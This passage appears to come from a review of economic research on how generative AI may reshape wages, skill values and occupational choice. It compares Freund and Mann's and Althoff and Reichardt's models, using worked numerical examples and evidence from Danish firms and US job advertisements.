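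To check whether a language model knows how people spend their working day, Freund and Mann had it write diaries for German occupations and compared them with a 2012 survey in which German workers reported their own time. The average correlation within an occupation was 0.54. Agreement was lowest for customer service clerks, keyboard clerks and clerks who record numbers and materials. A major reason is that these workers reported a lot of time on a task whose German name can mean either programming or using a computer. These are also the kinds of office work most exposed to language models, so the weights are least certain for the occupations where they most affect the projection. When Freund and Mann instead built weights from O\*NET's importance ratings, the wage effects followed the same pattern but were noticeably smaller.

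No survey tests people in 38 tasks, so Freund and Mann infer skills from wages and job choices. Like Lise and Postel-Vinay, they use the NLSY79, but without its aptitude tests. Their sample follows 6,033 workers from 1979 to 2018. Suppose, for example, that software engineering consists only of coding, and economics is half coding and half writing. Leaving out occupation terms and random shocks, someone with a log wage of 1.0 as an engineer and 0.8 as an economist must have a coding skill of 1.0 and a writing skill of 0.6. We can infer less about someone who has only worked as an economist, but they probably don't code well enough to do better as an engineer.

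In practice, they estimate the average and spread of each skill and the correlation between every pair, which makes 703 correlations. They assume that log skills follow a normal distribution. When they generate artificial workers from the estimated model and apply the method to them, they roughly recover the values they started with. This shows that the method works if the model is right. Comparisons with real data test the model itself, and the results are mixed:

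| | Data or earlier studies | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log wages | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Share of wage variance between occupations | 30% | 13% |
| Correlation of analytical and social skill | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of analytical and manual skill | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Correlation of social and manual skill | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.34 |

Of the three skill correlations, the first is at the edge of the range found in earlier studies and the last is outside it, although Freund and Mann describe all three as matching those studies. The model reproduces the number of people in each occupation very well (a correlation of 0.94), but is less accurate on each occupation's pay (0.49). In the model, as in real data, people who change occupation tend to move to one with similar tasks, which would be hard to explain if skills were either completely general or tied to one occupation.

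Another test applies the model to an earlier wave of technology. Replacing the model's pre-2000 task weights with the post-2000 ones reproduces two well-known trends, a rising return to social skill and a shift in employment from the middle of the wage distribution towards both ends. This is the most relevant test for a study of automation, but it doesn't show that the model can predict unseen data, because the estimation already uses wages and job choices from both periods.

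### Why some exposure helps and a lot of it hurts

Freund and Mann project the effects of generative AI using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of which O\*NET tasks language models could automate. If 60 percent of the statements in a task cluster are rated fully automatable, Freund and Mann assume that machines take over 60 percent of that task in every occupation. The tasks most affected involve processing information, such as analysing records. Freund and Mann also assume that machines are only just productive enough to be worth using, so the projection leaves out the larger gains that better machines would bring.

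Freund and Mann find that, on average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain and workers in highly exposed ones lose. This is because people choose jobs whose important tasks suit them. If the automated task is a small part of the job, most workers took the job because they were good at something else, which they can now do more of. If it is a large part, many took the job because they were good at the task that is now automated.

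A simple example gives the same pattern. Suppose a job has four tasks, three of them with equal weights, and a machine takes over the fourth. Suppose also that the typical worker's log skill in each task equals the task's weight, so people in the job are better at the tasks that matter more:

| Weight of the automated task | Skill in that task | Skill in each other task | Job transformation effect |
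|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.08 |

Freund and Mann support this explanation by running their projection with the task weights held fixed. The pattern of gains at moderate exposure and losses at high exposure then disappears for people who stay in their occupation.

These averages leave out most of what happens within an occupation. In the formula above, everyone in an occupation has the same exposure, which is multiplied by a skill difference that is negative for Eva and positive for Felix. More exposure therefore increases both her loss and his gain. Many studies of AI treat workers in the most exposed occupations as the ones at risk, but an exposure score indicates only how much wages in a job could change. Whether a worker would gain or lose depends on their own skills. In the projection, wage changes vary more among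 workers in highly exposed occupations than among those in less exposed ones.

Average wages by occupation can also be a misleading measure of how automation affects workers. In Freund and Mann's 2025 version, prices are fixed and machines take over all of one task, "processing and analyzing records". Average wages rise most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who held those jobs before automation lose on average. The occupation's average rises because many of the best record-keepers leave and people who are better at the remaining tasks replace them.

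By the same estimates, this turnover is larger for language models than for industrial robots. People differ widely in how well they analyse records or edit text, but much less in how well they do physical labour. When machines take over a task that everyone does about equally well, workers in the same occupation fare similarly, so exposure scores were probably a better guide to the effects of robots than to those of language models.

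### Who stays, who leaves and who moves in

Some workers lose and stay anyway. Eva could look for another job, but the jobs she is best suited to also involve records. Suppose she has two alternatives. One is a similar job with weights of 0.3 on records, 0.2 on customers, 0.2 on training and 0.3 on coordination, and an occupation term 0.1 lower than in her current job. The other is half repairs and half customer service, with the same occupation term as her current job. If automation changes none of these terms, her log wages relative to that common term are:

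| Eva's options | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Current job | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Similar job with more record processing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Repairs and customer service | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Eva's current job is still the best of the three, so she stays and loses 0.11. Freund and Mann call such workers "trapped". They find that when workers stay and earn less, wages in their two best alternative occupations also fall. If the repair job had been worth 0.50 to Eva, she would have taken it and lost only 0.06. A displaced worker's options therefore depend on whether the same machine is also changing the other jobs that worker could take.

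It is unclear whether the workers who lose the most are those who stay in highly exposed occupations or those who leave. In the main part of their June 2026 presentation, Freund and Mann report that both the largest gains and the largest losses are among stayers, but a supplementary slide shows the largest losses among leavers. In the 2025 version, stayers gain on average and leavers lose, which is closer to the supplementary slide, but that version models a different shock. Either way, staying in an exposed job does not by itself show that a worker has fared well under automation.

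People who move into exposed occupations tend to gain. Suppose Grace has the same skills as Felix, except that her skill in processing records is −0.6. Eva and Felix's job would have paid her 0.40 before automation and pays her 0.65 afterwards. If she was earning 0.50 elsewhere, she now moves and gains 0.15. Her low skill in processing records had kept her out of a job that otherwise suited her. Freund and Mann suggest, more speculatively, that AI that writes code may similarly open software engineering to people who are good at planning projects but cannot program.

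### Which skills gain value

Freund and Mann also group the 38 skills into broader types and calculate the return to each type, meaning how much more people earn when they have more of it. In their projection, the return to analytical skill falls, while the returns to social skill and to non-routine manual skill, the kind an electrician uses, rise. Workers with strong analytical skill are over-represented among the losers, and workers with strong non-routine manual skill among the winners. If Freund and Mann hold task weights fixed, the model does not predict these shifts.

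In this scenario analytical skill loses value, whereas Lindenlaub found that technology in the 1990s made cognitive skill more valuable in every job. The loss would be hard on the workers affected, since cognitive skill takes years to build by Lise and Postel-Vinay's estimates. Their measure of cognitive skill overlaps a good deal with Freund and Mann's measure of analytical skill, though the two are not the same. The gain for manual skill is less certain than the loss for analytical skill, because the scenario includes only language models, and better robots could take over some of the manual work too.

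Because high earners tend to have more analytical skill, low earners gain slightly more from the shock. Freund and Mann call this pattern "mildly progressive". The effects are small, with the average change at every wage level between a loss of about 1 percent and a gain of about 3 percent. The fall in the return to analytical skill probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. When they compare the automation of different tasks, the correlation between the change in that return and the advantage for low earners is only −0.24, so the change in the return accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the advantage.

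Other researchers disagree about who benefits. According to RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle also find that initially poorer groups gain more from generative AI on average, unlike in earlier episodes of technical change. But Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes suggestive evidence, based on the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, that AI raises productivity more in occupations that need a lot of expertise. Both results can be true, because Lichtinger is writing about predicted productivity, and a worker can become more productive while the skill that set them apart loses its value. The disagreement is another reason not to infer who gains and who loses directly from exposure ratings.

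### How far to trust the projection

The most serious weakness of Freund and Mann's model is that it has no search frictions. In the 2025 version, only 18 percent of simulated workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent of real ones. In the 2026 version, workers still change occupations too often. Freund and Mann acknowledge that the model may therefore overstate the wage gains of people who move into transformed jobs. It may also understate the losses of people who leave. In the model, Eva can start the repair job immediately, without waiting for an offer or losing pay that earlier rival bids had won her. Felix's gain could also be smaller than the model predicts. Its firms make no profit, so he gets the full value of his higher productivity, but under Lise and Postel-Vinay's auction his employer would usually keep some of it.

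Frictions may also distort the estimated skills. If a man stays an economist for ten years because no other employer makes him an offer, the method will attribute this to skills that suit economics unusually well. Freund and Mann accept that they probably overstate somewhat how specialised people are. The whole job transformation effect comes from specialisation, so the projected gains and losses may be too spread out. As a partial check, they gave workers higher productivity after a year in the same occupation. A bonus of 0.5 in logs, or about 65 percent, raised the share who stay to 67 percent, and they report that their results remained similar. The need for such a large bonus suggests that something important besides the skills in the model keeps people in their jobs.

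Skills in the model also never change. Freund and Mann therefore regard their 2025 results as applying to the first three to five years after automation. If people learn manual skill as quickly as Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate, the rise in the return to manual skill may not last even that long. Eva might also get better at serving customers once she spends half her time on it.

The model makes the convenient but restrictive assumption that each remaining task gets a share of the freed time in proportion to its old weight. A law firm whose junior staff no longer review documents might have them spend all the extra time with clients, which would change who benefits. The model also leaves out simplification, in which technology lowers the skill a task requires of a human. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) include simplification in their model.

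Finally, the projection depends on which tasks machines can do. The ratings date from 2024 and earlier, and Eloundou and colleagues produced them using people and GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. AI systems can now do much more. The choice of ratings also matters. Michael Webb built another measure from patents for a wider range of AI. Using that measure, Freund and Mann find that analysing natural phenomena is the most exposed of the 38 tasks and that processing records has only about average exposure.

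More capable AI would raise exposure, but it would not necessarily enlarge job transformation. If machines take over a fraction ζₖ of each task k, the new weights are

A′ₖ = (1 − ζₖ)Aₖ / Σ(1 − ζⱼ)Aⱼ,

so what matters is how much more they take over in some tasks than in others. If newer systems take over most of the record processing and little else, the results for Eva and Felix become more extreme. If they take over half of every task, the remaining work has exactly the same weights as before, and only the occupation-level effects change what she and Felix earn.

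## What happens when AI lowers the skill a task requires

AI can make a task easier for the person who still does it. For example, correcting a letter drafted by a language model takes less skill than writing one. Freund and Mann's model leaves out this effect, because in it a machine either takes over some of a task or leaves it as it was. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls the effect simplification and finds that it is the main reason AI would narrow wage inequality.

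Economists can model simplification only if tasks have a required skill level that technology can lower. In Freund and Mann's model, tasks have weights but no required skill levels, so Althoff and Reichardt build on Lise and Postel-Vinay's model instead. Theirs is its closest descendant in research on AI.

### A skill requirement for every task

Althoff and Reichardt model workers as having five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal). Each task requires a certain level of each skill, measured on O\*NET's scale from 1 to 7. For reading comprehension, 2 means following step-by-step instructions for filling in a form, 4 means understanding an email from management about new personnel policies, and 6 means reading a journal article about surgery.

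With x for the worker's skills and y for the task's requirements, the output of a task is

q = t · a · f(x, y) + m · K.

Here t is the share of the worker's time that goes to the task, and a is how productive human time is at it. K is the amount of capital, such as AI software, that does the task, and m is its productivity. The second term applies only to tasks that machines can do. The function f measures how well the worker fits the task:

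f(x, y) = Π xₖ^ωₖ × exp(−η Σ shortfallₖ²), where shortfallₖ = max(yₖ − xₖ, 0).

The first part multiplies the five skills together, each raised to its own power, so more skill raises output in every task. The second part reduces output when the worker falls short of a requirement, but not when the worker exceeds it.

An occupation combines the output of its tasks:

Y = [Σ θ^(1/ρ) · q^((ρ−1)/ρ)]^(ρ/(ρ−1)),

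where θ is a task's importance and ρ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Althoff and Reichardt take a value of 0.49 from earlier research, which means that tasks can't easily replace one another. Workers therefore spend more of their time on the tasks they do badly, whereas in Freund and Mann's model skill has no effect on how people divide their time.

Employers compete for workers, so the wage equals what the worker adds to revenue:

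w = p · Γ^(1/(1−ρ)) · Π xₖ^ωₖ · [Σ θ · a^(ρ−1) · exp(−η Σ shortfallₖ²)^(ρ−1)]^(1/(ρ−1)).

Here p is the price of the occupation's output, Γ is the share of revenue that goes to workers instead of machines, and the outer sum covers only the tasks that people still do. Without machines, and with small shortfalls, this is close to

ln w ≈ ln p + Σ ωₖ ln xₖ − η × (average squared shortfall across the occupation's tasks).

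Every year from age 25 to 64, workers choose among 93 occupations. They consider the wage, how much they like the work, the cost of changing occupation and what they would learn. Learning follows the rule

xₖ(next year) = (1 − δ)xₖ + Σ t · shortfallₖ · e^(−λ · shortfallₖ),

where the sum runs over the worker's tasks and δ is the rate of forgetting. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's rule, people learn faster the further they are below the requirement. Here they learn fastest when the shortfall is 1/λ, and they learn little from tasks that are far too hard. Employers decide how workers spend their time and consider only current output, so they never assign a task for the sake of what the worker would learn from it.

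### Three ways to change a task

The model separates three effects of technology by what each one alters:

| Change | What it alters | Who becomes more productive at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Raises a, the productivity of human time | Everyone, by the same proportion |
| Automation | Lets a machine do the whole task | No one, because people stop doing it |
| Simplification | Lowers y, the skill requirement | Only people who fell short of the old requirement |

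Suppose a task requires a verbal skill of 5 and AI lowers the requirement to 4. The next table shows a worker's productivity relative to someone who meets the requirement, leaving out the general value of skill, and how many points of skill the worker would gain in a year spent entirely on this task. The calculations use the estimate of 0.044 for η and a round value of 3 for λ, and assume that both refer to the 1 to 7 scale.

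| Verbal skill | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain | Learning before | Learning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 14.1% | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 4.5% | 0.050 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.1% | 0.112 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The least skilled worker gains the most because the penalty depends on the square of the shortfall. If a worker starts d points short of the requirement (d ≥ 1), lowering it by one point raises their log productivity by η(2d − 1).

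The two middle workers stop learning because the task no longer demands anything they can't already do. The least skilled worker learns faster because the task used to be far too hard and is now within reach. Simplifying a task can therefore speed up learning for some people even if it slows learning on average.

### Estimating the model

Like Lise and Postel-Vinay, Althoff and Reichardt use the NLSY79 and infer people's later skills from the jobs they held. For each candidate set of learning parameters, they regress log wages on skills, squared shortfalls and occupation. They keep the set that best explains people's wages and their occupations at the end of their careers, when people no longer have future learning to consider.

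Ten percent more mathematical skill raises productivity in every task by about 8 percent, and ten percent more social skill raises it by about 5 percent. Being one point short of what a task requires in one skill lowers productivity by 4.3 percent. People who score higher on a general aptitude test learn faster from tasks that are too hard for them.

Althoff and Reichardt estimate the rate of forgetting, δ, at 0.0003 a year, which means an unused skill would take about 2,300 years to fall by half. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's 2017 draft, manual skill falls by half in less than two years. Both teams use the same survey and similar tests, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong. If Althoff and Reichardt are right, Daniel could return to the workshop after ten years in the office with no noticeable loss of manual skill.

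People also start out much more alike than the workers in the table above. Estimated initial skill averages 3.11, with a standard deviation of only about 0.22. Lowering a requirement from 5 to 4 raises productivity by about 15 percent for a worker one standard deviation below the average and by about 11 percent for a worker one standard deviation above it. The difference is small for one skill, but simplification usually affects several skills and many tasks at once.

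### Asking language models about 19,530 tasks

O\*NET rates the skills that each occupation requires, but not the skills that each task requires. Althoff and Reichardt therefore asked language models O\*NET's own questions about each task. With 19,530 tasks and 35 skills, this took 683,550 questions per model. When they average the answers by occupation, the correlations with O\*NET's ratings are between 0.79 and 0.93. They could check the ratings of different tasks within an occupation only for economists. The models' average rating for those tasks has a correlation of 0.70 with the average rating of two human experts, whose ratings have a correlation of 0.66 with each other.

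They then asked how much time AI would save on each task, whether it could do at least 90 percent of the task by itself, and how much skill the task would require with AI's help. They asked this for three scenarios, which they took from a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues:

| Scenario | What AI can do | Tasks it can do alone | Fall in the 90-10 wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 14% | 13% |
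| Moderate | Almost all of those that take five days; robots wash dishes as fast as people | 22% | 24% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 37% | 33% |

The 90-10 ratio in the last column is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th. Althoff and Reichardt consider the slow scenario the closest to what AI could do when they wrote, but in software AI can already do more than that scenario describes.

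The main results use answers from a single language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and its estimates of time savings are suspiciously uniform. Althoff and Reichardt compare them with 20 experiments in which people worked with and without AI. The experimental results range from a 65 percent gain among software developers to a 19 percent loss among experienced developers who used early-2025 tools, but Qwen's estimate is 30 percent for 17 of the 20 experiments. The estimates therefore match the average gain fairly well but miss most of the differences between tasks. This probably helps explain why augmentation has so little effect on inequality in the economic model, since speeding up every task about equally can't favour one worker over another.

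The evidence for simplification comes partly from the same experiments. In customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for less skilled staff. An AI tool that suggested routes to taxi drivers helped only the less skilled drivers. But in a trial with Google's developers, senior staff gained more. Althoff and Reichardt also find that job advertisements have used less specialist language since 2022 in the occupations where they predict more simplification. This fits their account, but the wording could also have changed because AI took over the specialist tasks or because employers used AI to write the advertisements.

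None of these checks tests the predicted fall in skill requirements task by task. The human experts also rated the skill that tasks require when AI helps, and again roughly agreed with the language models. But the two sets of ratings could agree on which tasks are hard, with and without AI, and still disagree about how much easier AI makes each task. The model also leaves out seven of O\*NET's 35 skills, including time management and critical thinking, which are two of the four skills whose requirements AI lowers most, according to the ratings.

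### Who gains in the moderate scenario

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent and the model's 90-10 wage ratio falls by 24 percent, from 2.96 to about 2.25. People at the bottom of the wage distribution gain most, and those at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing. The model's starting ratio is lower than the 4.01 in the survey, partly because the model leaves out region, race and sex, so the real ratio might fall by less than 24 percent.

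Augmentation alone would raise average wages by 22 percent and automation alone by 8 percent. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Simplification lowers inequality within occupations by helping less skilled workers more, and between occupations by letting more people enter demanding ones. Before AI, differences in skill requirements explain about 73 percent of the variation in what occupations can charge for their output, and simplification reduces the premium for demanding work.

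By itself, simplification lowers average wages by 3 percent because people learn less, even though it makes no one less productive at a given level of skill. Before AI, the average worker's verbal skill is 3.58, 0.47 above the average at the start of a career. With AI it is 3.34, so AI removes about half of that gain. An experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Althoff and Reichardt cite, also found that using AI slows people's learning of new skills.

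Althoff and Reichardt calculate the total productivity gain from the time-saving ratings, subtract the part that simplification explains, and call the rest augmentation. If the language models overestimate how much easier tasks become, this method overstates the fall in inequality and understates augmentation.

All five skills lose value, verbal skill the most and manual and mathematical skill the least. The ranking is more certain than the details. In a November 2025 draft, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) found that the return to mathematical skill would rise rather than fall. The differences are also small. An extra point of verbal skill at the start of a career lowers a person's gain from AI by 0.8 percent, and one point is more than four standard deviations of initial skill. In the long run, the average gain for new workers is equivalent to a permanent 37 percent wage rise.

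Occupations that gain workers often lose relative pay. Architecture and engineering is one of the two groups with the largest gains in employment and the largest falls in average wages, because simplifying the work lets in many people who could not have done it before. Part of the fall in wages comes from this change in who works there. By contrast, building cleaning and maintenance loses workers and has the largest rise in average wages.

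Engineering is also among the college majors that gain value relative to others, while law, political science and philosophy lose it. Engineering can gain value while engineers' pay falls because the calculation for majors uses only the skills that each subject teaches. A student choosing a major would also need to know how wages change in the occupations its graduates usually enter.

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes two opposing effects of AI on an occupation's pay. AI raises pay by making each worker more productive and lowers it by increasing the number of people who can do the job. The paper's model has one skill and no learning, and Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge that it captures part of the effect of simplification. A model with one skill can therefore predict that inequality falls, but predicting which skills lose value and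 where displaced workers can go requires a model with several.

### The cost of adopting AI

These results assume that everyone uses AI. In practice, people with less education have taken it up more slowly, although they stand to gain more from simplification. Althoff and Reichardt therefore add a cost c, which takes up a fraction of the worker's output. An employer adopts AI for a worker only if

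(1 − c) × output with AI, after paying for the machines > output without AI.

They infer the cost c from surveys of who used generative AI at work in 2024, comparing people in the same occupation. It ranges from 0.28 for the slowest learners to 0.22 for the fastest. With these costs, the 90-10 wage ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24 percent, and average wages rise by 0.3 percent instead of 28 percent.

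The average gain nearly vanishes because a worker who gains 28 percent and then loses a quarter ends up about 4 percent below where they started. Many employers therefore don't adopt AI, and those who do lose much of the benefit. The wage distribution still narrows, so gains at the bottom must come with losses for other workers. Even people who don't use AI can lose, because simplifying tasks lets more workers compete with them.

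The 0.3 percent figure is probably too low for the long run. The method assumes that adoption cost too much for anyone who didn't use AI in 2024, but some people hadn't tried it yet and some employers may not have allowed it. It also assumes that adoption costs will stay at their 2024 level even when AI is much better. Althoff and Reichardt expect these costs to fall and describe the estimate as conservative. The 28 percent figure is probably too high, because it assumes that adoption costs nothing.

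### Removing hard tasks and removing easy ones

Automation can also change how much skill a job requires, even if each remaining task is as hard as before. David Autor and Neil Thompson modeled this in their 2025 article *Expertise*. Freund and Mann explain that in this model, experts can do the work of less expert people but not the reverse. If machines take over a job's expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment tends to rise and wages to fall. Automating the inexpert tasks tends to raise wages and reduce employment, because fewer people can do what remains.

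The fit function gives the same result. Suppose a job has two equally important tasks that require levels of 5 and 3 in the same skill. Apart from the general value of skill, a worker at level 3 produces about 8 percent less than one at level 5. This gap disappears if a machine takes over the harder task, but grows to 16 percent if the machine takes over the easier one.

Autor and Thompson use this idea to explain why automating routine tasks often raised wages in the occupations that did most of them, even though employment there declined. The idea implies that to predict a job's pay, we need to know both what share of its tasks AI can do and whether those tasks are the hard ones.

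Althoff and Reichardt find that AI causes little of this indirect simplification. For example, they predict that telemarketing will lose many jobs because AI can do all 12 of its tasks, but that relative wages in the broader group of sales workers will hardly change.

### Why the two models disagree about automation

Both models predict that AI will narrow wage inequality, but they give different reasons:

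| | Freund and Mann | Althoff and Reichardt |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 38, one for each task | 5, with a required level in each task |
| Source of skill estimates | Wages and job choices | Test scores, wages and job choices |
| Do skills change? | No | Yes, through work |
| Cost saving when a machine takes over a task | Close to zero | 27% |
| Effect of automation on relative wages | Large | Small |
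| Return to social skill | Rises | Falls |
| Main reason inequality narrows | Analytical skill loses value | Tasks require less skill |

Freund and Mann's model and Althoff and Reichardt's model give different predictions about automation mainly because they make different assumptions about how specialised people are. In Freund and Mann's model, a worker can be much better at processing records than at anything else, so she loses a lot when a machine takes over that task. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers differ in their relative strengths only because they meet some of a job's requirements and fall short of others. Two workers who meet all the requirements have the same relative strengths in the job's tasks, so automation can't help one and harm the other.

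If an occupation's productivity rises by 10 percent and nobody changes jobs, its wages rise by less than 10 percent because the price of its output falls. They rise by about 3.6 percent in Althoff and Reichardt's model and by 5 percent in Freund and Mann's, a difference too small to explain much of the disagreement. The difference in cost savings mainly affects average wages.

Althoff and Reichardt probably understate how specialised people are. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's 2017 draft, a cognitive shortfall of a fifth of the scale reduces a mid-range job's output by about 60 percent. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the loss is about 6 percent for a shortfall of a fifth of the 1 to 7 scale. The scales differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Lise and Postel-Vinay infer the penalty largely from which jobs people take, whereas Althoff and Reichardt infer it from the wages of people already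 in a job. Someone who holds a job that looks too hard for them often has abilities that the tests missed, which makes shortfalls look less harmful than they are. Errors in the task ratings would have the same effect.

Freund and Mann accept that they probably err in the other direction. Comparing the models' predictions of job changes with the data helps somewhat in choosing between them. Althoff and Reichardt include a cost of changing occupation, equivalent to 29 percent of a year's wages. In their model, 86 percent of workers stay in the same occupation each year, close to the 90 percent in the data. But the correlation between predicted and actual moves among the 93 occupations is only 0.20, compared with 0.55 for Freund and Mann. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because Althoff and Reichardt use logarithms, but they suggest that five skills are too few to predict which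 job a displaced worker will take next.

The disagreement over social skill matters most for career advice. Freund and Mann predict that social skill gains value because AI leaves most social tasks to people, who then spend more time on them. Althoff and Reichardt predict that it loses value because AI also makes social tasks easier. Both effects could occur at once, but neither model includes both a detailed set of task skills and tasks that AI makes easier.

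### If nobody can be unemployed

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, some occupations lose more than half of their workers, but everyone who leaves finds other work immediately, so total employment cannot fall. This is a strong assumption. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that technology that makes workers more productive can reduce employment if workers and machines are strong complements, because firms then struggle to expand output in proportion.

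The assumption matters most for the finding that AI benefits almost all current workers. In the moderate scenario, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that workers gain the equivalent of 15 to 45 percent higher wages for the rest of their lives. This estimate includes the cost of changing occupation but not time spent without a job. Older workers' gains vary the most, since some have invested in the wrong skills and have few years left to adjust. They would also have the least time to recover from long unemployment.

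Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle's model gives a smaller gain. According to RFBerlin, they predict that language models will raise total real income by about 8.7 percent, and the incomes of people who did not finish high school by about 9.3 percent. These gains also depend on people changing occupation, and the effects would be more unequal if switching were harder.

Search frictions would also change the effects of simplification. When a job requires less skill, a less skilled worker's match with that employer is more likely to produce a positive surplus. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's model, such a worker could accept more job offers and would attract more rival bids once employed. But the first employer would keep most of the gain until a rival made an offer, so wages at the bottom would rise more slowly than in a competitive market.

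Employers may also change which tasks a job includes, which Althoff and Reichardt hold fixed. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a job's wage bill is the total skill it demands multiplied by the total time it takes. Suppose one task needs 3 units of skill for one hour and another needs 1 unit for three hours. A job that combines them costs (3 + 1) × (1 + 3) = 16, while two separate jobs cost (3 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 6, plus the cost of the time spent handing over the work. Lower skill requirements reduce the extra cost of combining tasks, but they can also make hand-overs cheaper, so jobs could become broader or narrower. If employers combine a simplified task with one that is still hard, less skilled workers may still not qualify for the job.

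## Evidence from automating firms and displaced workers

Freund and Mann, and Althoff and Reichardt, simulate what happens when machines change a job, so their results depend on how they model skills and tasks. Records of firms that bought machines and of workers who lost their jobs provide a partial check on those results. Most of these records predate generative AI and concern machinery, computers and software.

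### What Danish firms ask for after they automate

Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026), in *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, link Danish firms' 2008–2021 accounts to the text of their job advertisements. They count a firm as automating in the year of its largest machinery investment, if that investment exceeds €15,000 and is more than four times the firm's yearly average. About 31 percent of firms (4,982) meet this test. Import records suggest that most of this investment is in equipment that works by itself, such as industrial robots and computer-controlled lathes.

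They use a language model to find the skills mentioned in 58,728 advertisements, and sort these skills into three groups. Soft skills are general, such as problem-solving and working with others. Complex hard skills, such as engineering, usually require higher education, and simpler hard skills, such as administrative support, do not.

Demand for a skill can change because firms advertise different occupations or because they ask for different skills in the same occupations. Let w be an occupation's share of advertisements and S a skill's share of everything the occupation asks for, both before automation. The change in total demand for the skill is then

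Σ Δw · S + Σ w · ΔS + Σ Δw · ΔS.

The first sum is the change between occupations, the second is the change within them, and the third arises when both change together. Suppose half of a firm's advertisements are for managers, with a soft-skill share of 0.4, and half are for clerks, with a soft-skill share of 0.5. After automation, managers make up 60 percent of advertisements and their soft-skill share rises to 0.5, while the clerks' stays at 0.5. The three sums are −0.01, 0.05 and 0.01, so total demand for soft skills rises by 0.05.

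By this method, the share of the adjustment that comes from changes within occupations ranges from 14 percent for complex hard skills among managers and professionals to 39 percent for simpler hard skills among administrative and service staff. These percentages ignore plus and minus signs, so the example above would give 0.05/0.07, or 71 percent. They also come from comparing the same firms before and after automation without a control group, so they don't show how much of the change automation caused.

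Hellsten and colleagues estimate this by comparing firms that have just automated with firms that will automate later. The effect is the change in the first group since the year before its investment, minus the change in the second group over the same years. Firms that never automate would be a worse comparison because they differ in size and revenue. The two groups were on similar paths before the first group invested, although firms still choose when to invest.

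| Effect of automation | Managers and professionals | Administrative and service staff | Production and elementary workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft skills' share of requirements | Up 8 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Complex hard skills' share | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Simpler hard skills' share | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | No clear change | No clear change |
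| Hiring | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Employment | Roughly stable | Falls | Falls |
| Retraining courses per 100 workers | No clear change | No clear change | Up 5 |

The rise in soft skills among managers and professionals is large, since these skills made up 43 percent of their requirements before automation. It also appears within narrower occupations, including chief executives, so it does not come only from firms advertising different management jobs. But it disappears when Hellsten and colleagues identify automation from machinery imports instead of firms' accounts.

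If the effect is real, it counts against Freund and Mann's assumption that the remaining tasks share the freed time in proportion to their old weights. Machines on the factory floor take over few of a manager's tasks, so under that assumption the manager's job should hardly change. Hellsten and colleagues instead let tasks that support the machines, such as coordination, gain extra weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^θ for supporting tasks, and ∝ old weight for other remaining tasks.

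In Eva's job, removing record processing raised the weight of coordinating projects from 0.3 to 0.375. If e^θ is 1.5 for coordination, its weight rises to 0.47.

Automation affects production workers mainly through hiring. Total employment in automating firms ends up about 8 percent lower because they hire fewer people, while the number who leave each year stays the same. Existing workers therefore mostly keep their jobs, but people who might have started there have fewer chances to learn the work. Skill requirements may also have changed more than the job advertisements suggest. The skill categories were designed mainly for professional jobs and may miss the skills needed to run machinery, and the extra retraining suggests that existing workers needed new skills.

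### Occupations that borrow one another's skills

Over a longer period, American employers have come to ask for a broader range of skills. *Occupational Skill Mixing Under Breakthrough GPTs* (Li, 2026) compares online job advertisements from 2010 and 2024. Nearly half of the skills listed for an average occupation in 2024 were not listed for it in 2010, and almost all of these additions had already appeared in other occupations. Li calls this skill mixing. Low-skill occupations mostly take on skills from high-skill ones, especially computer and analytical skills.

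Counting skills says nothing about how much each one matters, and longer advertisements could raise the count. Li therefore also measures how evenly an occupation uses K skills:

mixing = Σyₖ / √(K × Σyₖ²),

which equals 1 when every requirement is the same. Li (2023), in *Optimal Skill Mixing Under Technological Advancements*, an earlier version, gives the example of maids and housekeeping cleaners. In 2005, their requirements were 0.06 for analytical skill, 0.11 for computer skill and 0.31 for interpersonal skill, so their mixing score was 0.83. By 2018 the requirements were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.32, and the score was 0.98. That took the occupation from the bottom of the 2005 ranking to near the middle.

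About four-fifths of the rise in this kind of mixing between 2005 and 2018 occurred within occupations, compared with at most 39 percent of the adjustment in Denmark. The two figures measure different things, because Li tracks the balance of skills across the whole economy for 13 years, while Hellsten and colleagues track each group of skills for a few years around an investment.

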